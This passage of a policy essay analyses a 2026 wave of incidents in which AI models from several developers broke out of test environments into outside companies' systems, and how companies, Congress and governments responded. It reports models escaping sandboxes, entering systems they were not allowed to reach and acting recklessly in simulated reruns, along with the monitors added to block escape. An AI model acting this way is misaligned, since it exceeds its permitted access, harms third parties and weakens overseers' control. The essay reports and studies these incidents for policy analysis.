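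OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July Anthropic reported three incidents. Meta reported one on 5 August. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May (Willison, 2026). Anthropic then disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

Measured the same way as in the older cases, the gap between harm and public exposure ranged from days at Hugging Face to more than seven months for Anthropic's earliest incident. Robodebt's victims received letters, but the public could find out about these incidents only if a victim noticed the intrusion or a developer looked for it and chose to report it.

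Most people also lost nothing they could see. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, but after OpenAI came forward, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). A public revolt is unlikely to start when the victim is a forgiving technology company. The lack of a motive probably reduced anger too, as it did in the experiments on biased algorithms. The intrusions clearly met one of the conditions that MIRI's writers set for a warning shot, that AI be the cause, but they hardly met the condition of being visceral.

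### What the companies changed

In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, published on 26 August 2026, OpenAI itself called the breach a "warning shot" for the company and the world. It had locked away the model mainly responsible, delayed some of its most advanced training and tightened its security. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own investigation of the models' behaviour on the same day.

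Anthropic stopped outside organisations from running hacking tests on its unreleased models, briefly stopped running its own, and paused the riskier parts of its training for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the tests and most of the training had resumed by 31 August. If a model seems to be trying to escape a test, an automated monitor now blocks it and alerts a person. Outside testers must check that the environment is sealed before every test.

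Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real. It admitted that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what a model believed based on what the model wrote. The correction took about six weeks. Anthropic also gave METR wide access to its records and staff for an independent inquiry.

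The September report is a decent test of whether engineers can learn from small accidents. Anthropic built a simulated version of its most worrying incident and tested several models in it. Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for the incident, took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while two newer models did so in about 30%. That is real progress, although Anthropic is cautious about how well the simulation predicts real-world behaviour. But the investigators found no single cause for the model's biased reasoning. They could make the bad behaviour rarer without fully explaining it, as critics of the comparison with plane crashes would have predicted.

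Public anger can't explain much of this, because some of the work had started before the public knew about any intrusion. In April, Anthropic began a freeze of about a month on changes to the tasks it uses for one stage of training, because staff couldn't check new tasks as fast as others were producing them. Staff found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. Around the same time, the company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

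After the intrusions, the loudest calls for restraint came from people inside the industry who understood the technical reports, not from crowds. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry thought the letter had caused the pauses in training, but Anthropic linked its own pauses to the incidents.

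Employees can't always keep up that pressure. In October OpenAI fired three people, one of whom believed the firing was for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). That is one side's account, but it points to a weakness in relying on staff, because a company can dismiss them far more easily than it can dismiss a regulator. Companies can likewise drop the new safeguards they adopted.

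### Anthropic delays its next model

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend.

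Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from making models more capable to alignment and other projects, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). It will wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026). Anthropic kept selling its existing models, so customers lost no service.

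Amodei wrote that the delay was "not due to any safety or security incidents" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This may be literally true, but the summer's intrusions may still have influenced the decision. Security is one of the two reasons for the delay, and Anthropic had said in August that the July incidents made stronger security even more urgent than it had thought. There is less evidence that public opinion mattered, though most Americans told pollsters that AI was moving too fast.

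Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) estimates that six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Both could be right. One company can lose much of its lead in six weeks, while the field as a whole barely slows because everyone else keeps going.

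### Washington after the intrusions

Hendrix reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI, wins". His administration still responded, mainly through security officials. In October it announced a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. The force later set the 31 December deadline for the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors. This was faster than any legislation could have been, but it relies on voluntary commitments.

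Members of Congress quickly called for new rules. Two days after Meta's admission, the Office of Sen. Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in a letter that Congress couldn't wait for a worse incident before setting federal rules on testing, containment and disclosure. By mid-September, senators were negotiating a draft bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, pressed for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

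Campaign groups, including ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies, also cited the summer's incidents in a letter to the Senate's leaders on 16 September. They asked for mandatory government safety standards, compulsory independent audits, and no weakening of strong state laws. Many of these groups represent consumers or families, so the letter falls between expert advice and public pressure.

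None of this produced a law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the floor of the House of Representatives by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

By 4 December, none of the three stronger bills in Congress had become law. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate and block models, but the bills differ in how much control it would have.

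| Bill | Main backers | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Lori Trahan | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and one Republican, Celeste Maloy | Government evaluators inside AI companies, liability for harm to third parties, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

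The intrusions didn't prompt all of this legislation, since Trahan and Obernolte's June draft came before anyone outside the companies knew of a breach. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national standards, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Such a bill would have been very hard to write in two days.

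The bills became stronger afterwards. On 19 November, the SAFE AI Act's sponsors released an outline (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Their draft would make developers liable when a model does something unintended that harms a third party, which fits the Hugging Face breach quite closely. But the sponsors were also writing after an election in which attacking the AI industry had looked politically useful, and nobody can cleanly separate the breach's influence from the election's.

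Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act immediately, most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If AI kept improving at its recent pace, developers would release several newer generations of models before the first evaluators began work.

### Declarations in Paris, London and New York

International responses were mostly appeals. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share warnings about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) points out that the call has no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China didn't sign, nor did Google and Meta, two of the four companies whose models had broken into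 outside systems.

Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He wants to use Britain's 2027 chairmanship of the G20 group of large economies to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, independent checks and incident reporting.

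Burnham seems to want international principles before a British AI law, although a parliamentary committee asked for one in September. Waiting would keep British companies from facing rules their rivals escape. But one reluctant power can hold up an international agreement, and Britain could pass at least a reporting duty by itself in the meantime.

The Chernobyl accident led to two binding conventions within five months. Four and a half months after OpenAI's admission, governments had a voluntary declaration and two proposals for talks. The comparison is harsh, since Chernobyl killed people and spread fallout to other countries, including Sweden, while nobody died in the intrusions. It does suggest that diplomats find it much harder to secure binding agreements after a technical near miss.

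### Did visible harm bring binding rules faster?

| Episode | Trigger | First concession | Who gave way | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Removal from ChatGPT, August 2025 | 3 days | OpenAI | Retired from ChatGPT again; no new rule |
| Muse Image | Tagging feature, July 2026 | 3 days | Meta | Feature withdrawn in July; no new rule |
| Grok | Sexualised images, around January 2026 | About 2 weeks | X | EU ban in force |
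| Test intrusions | Public reports from July 2026 | Days to weeks | Mainly OpenAI and Anthropic | Voluntary safeguards; three US bills, none of them law |
| Anthropic's delay | The company's own safety standard | Not a response to a protest | Anthropic | Pretraining put off until January |

Public anger clearly drove the first three responses. Experts, employees and security officials drove most of the response to the intrusions, and Congress listened to both them and voters. The Grok scandal, which had the most visible victims, is the only episode in the table that has led to a binding rule.

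The difference in speed is less significant than it looks. Lawmakers had almost a year after the Grok scandal to put a working ban in place, while the intrusions had been public for less than five months. When the Grok scandal was equally old, in mid-May, the nudification ban was only a provisional deal. Different lawmakers also handled the two cases, and one group already had a suitable bill halfway through the legislative process.

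In October 2023, a classmate used AI to make fake nude pictures of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas. She and other victims campaigned for a law, and in May 2025 the president signed the Take It Down Act, which makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The law took 19 months, so by that standard Congress isn't yet late in responding to the intrusions. But this law passed with almost no opposition, while Congress has debated general AI rules for years without passing them.

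Visible victims were probably only part of the reason. Hardly any company wants to defend making nude pictures of strangers, so banning such pictures costs the industry little. A regulator that could block a new model would threaten the main business of some of the world's most valuable companies. Narrow harms tend to be easier to see and to cost the industry less to ban, so we can't tell from these few cases which matters more. In the older cases, cost seemed to matter at least as much as visibility.

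Some binding rules on frontier AI came without a visible disaster. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows that the EU's duties for developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks. California's and New York's frontier AI laws also date from 2025, months before the intrusions. In these places, experts and a few determined legislators got rules passed on dangers that had not yet harmed anyone. The state laws were easier for companies to accept because they focus on disclosure, but the EU's duties go further.

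The EU's delay of its rules for high-risk AI is an exception in the other direction. The Dutch childcare scandal had many identifiable victims, yet European lawmakers postponed the duties that would apply to similar systems. Visible victims may help most while their pictures are still in the news, and by 2026 attention to the Dutch parents had peaked five years earlier.
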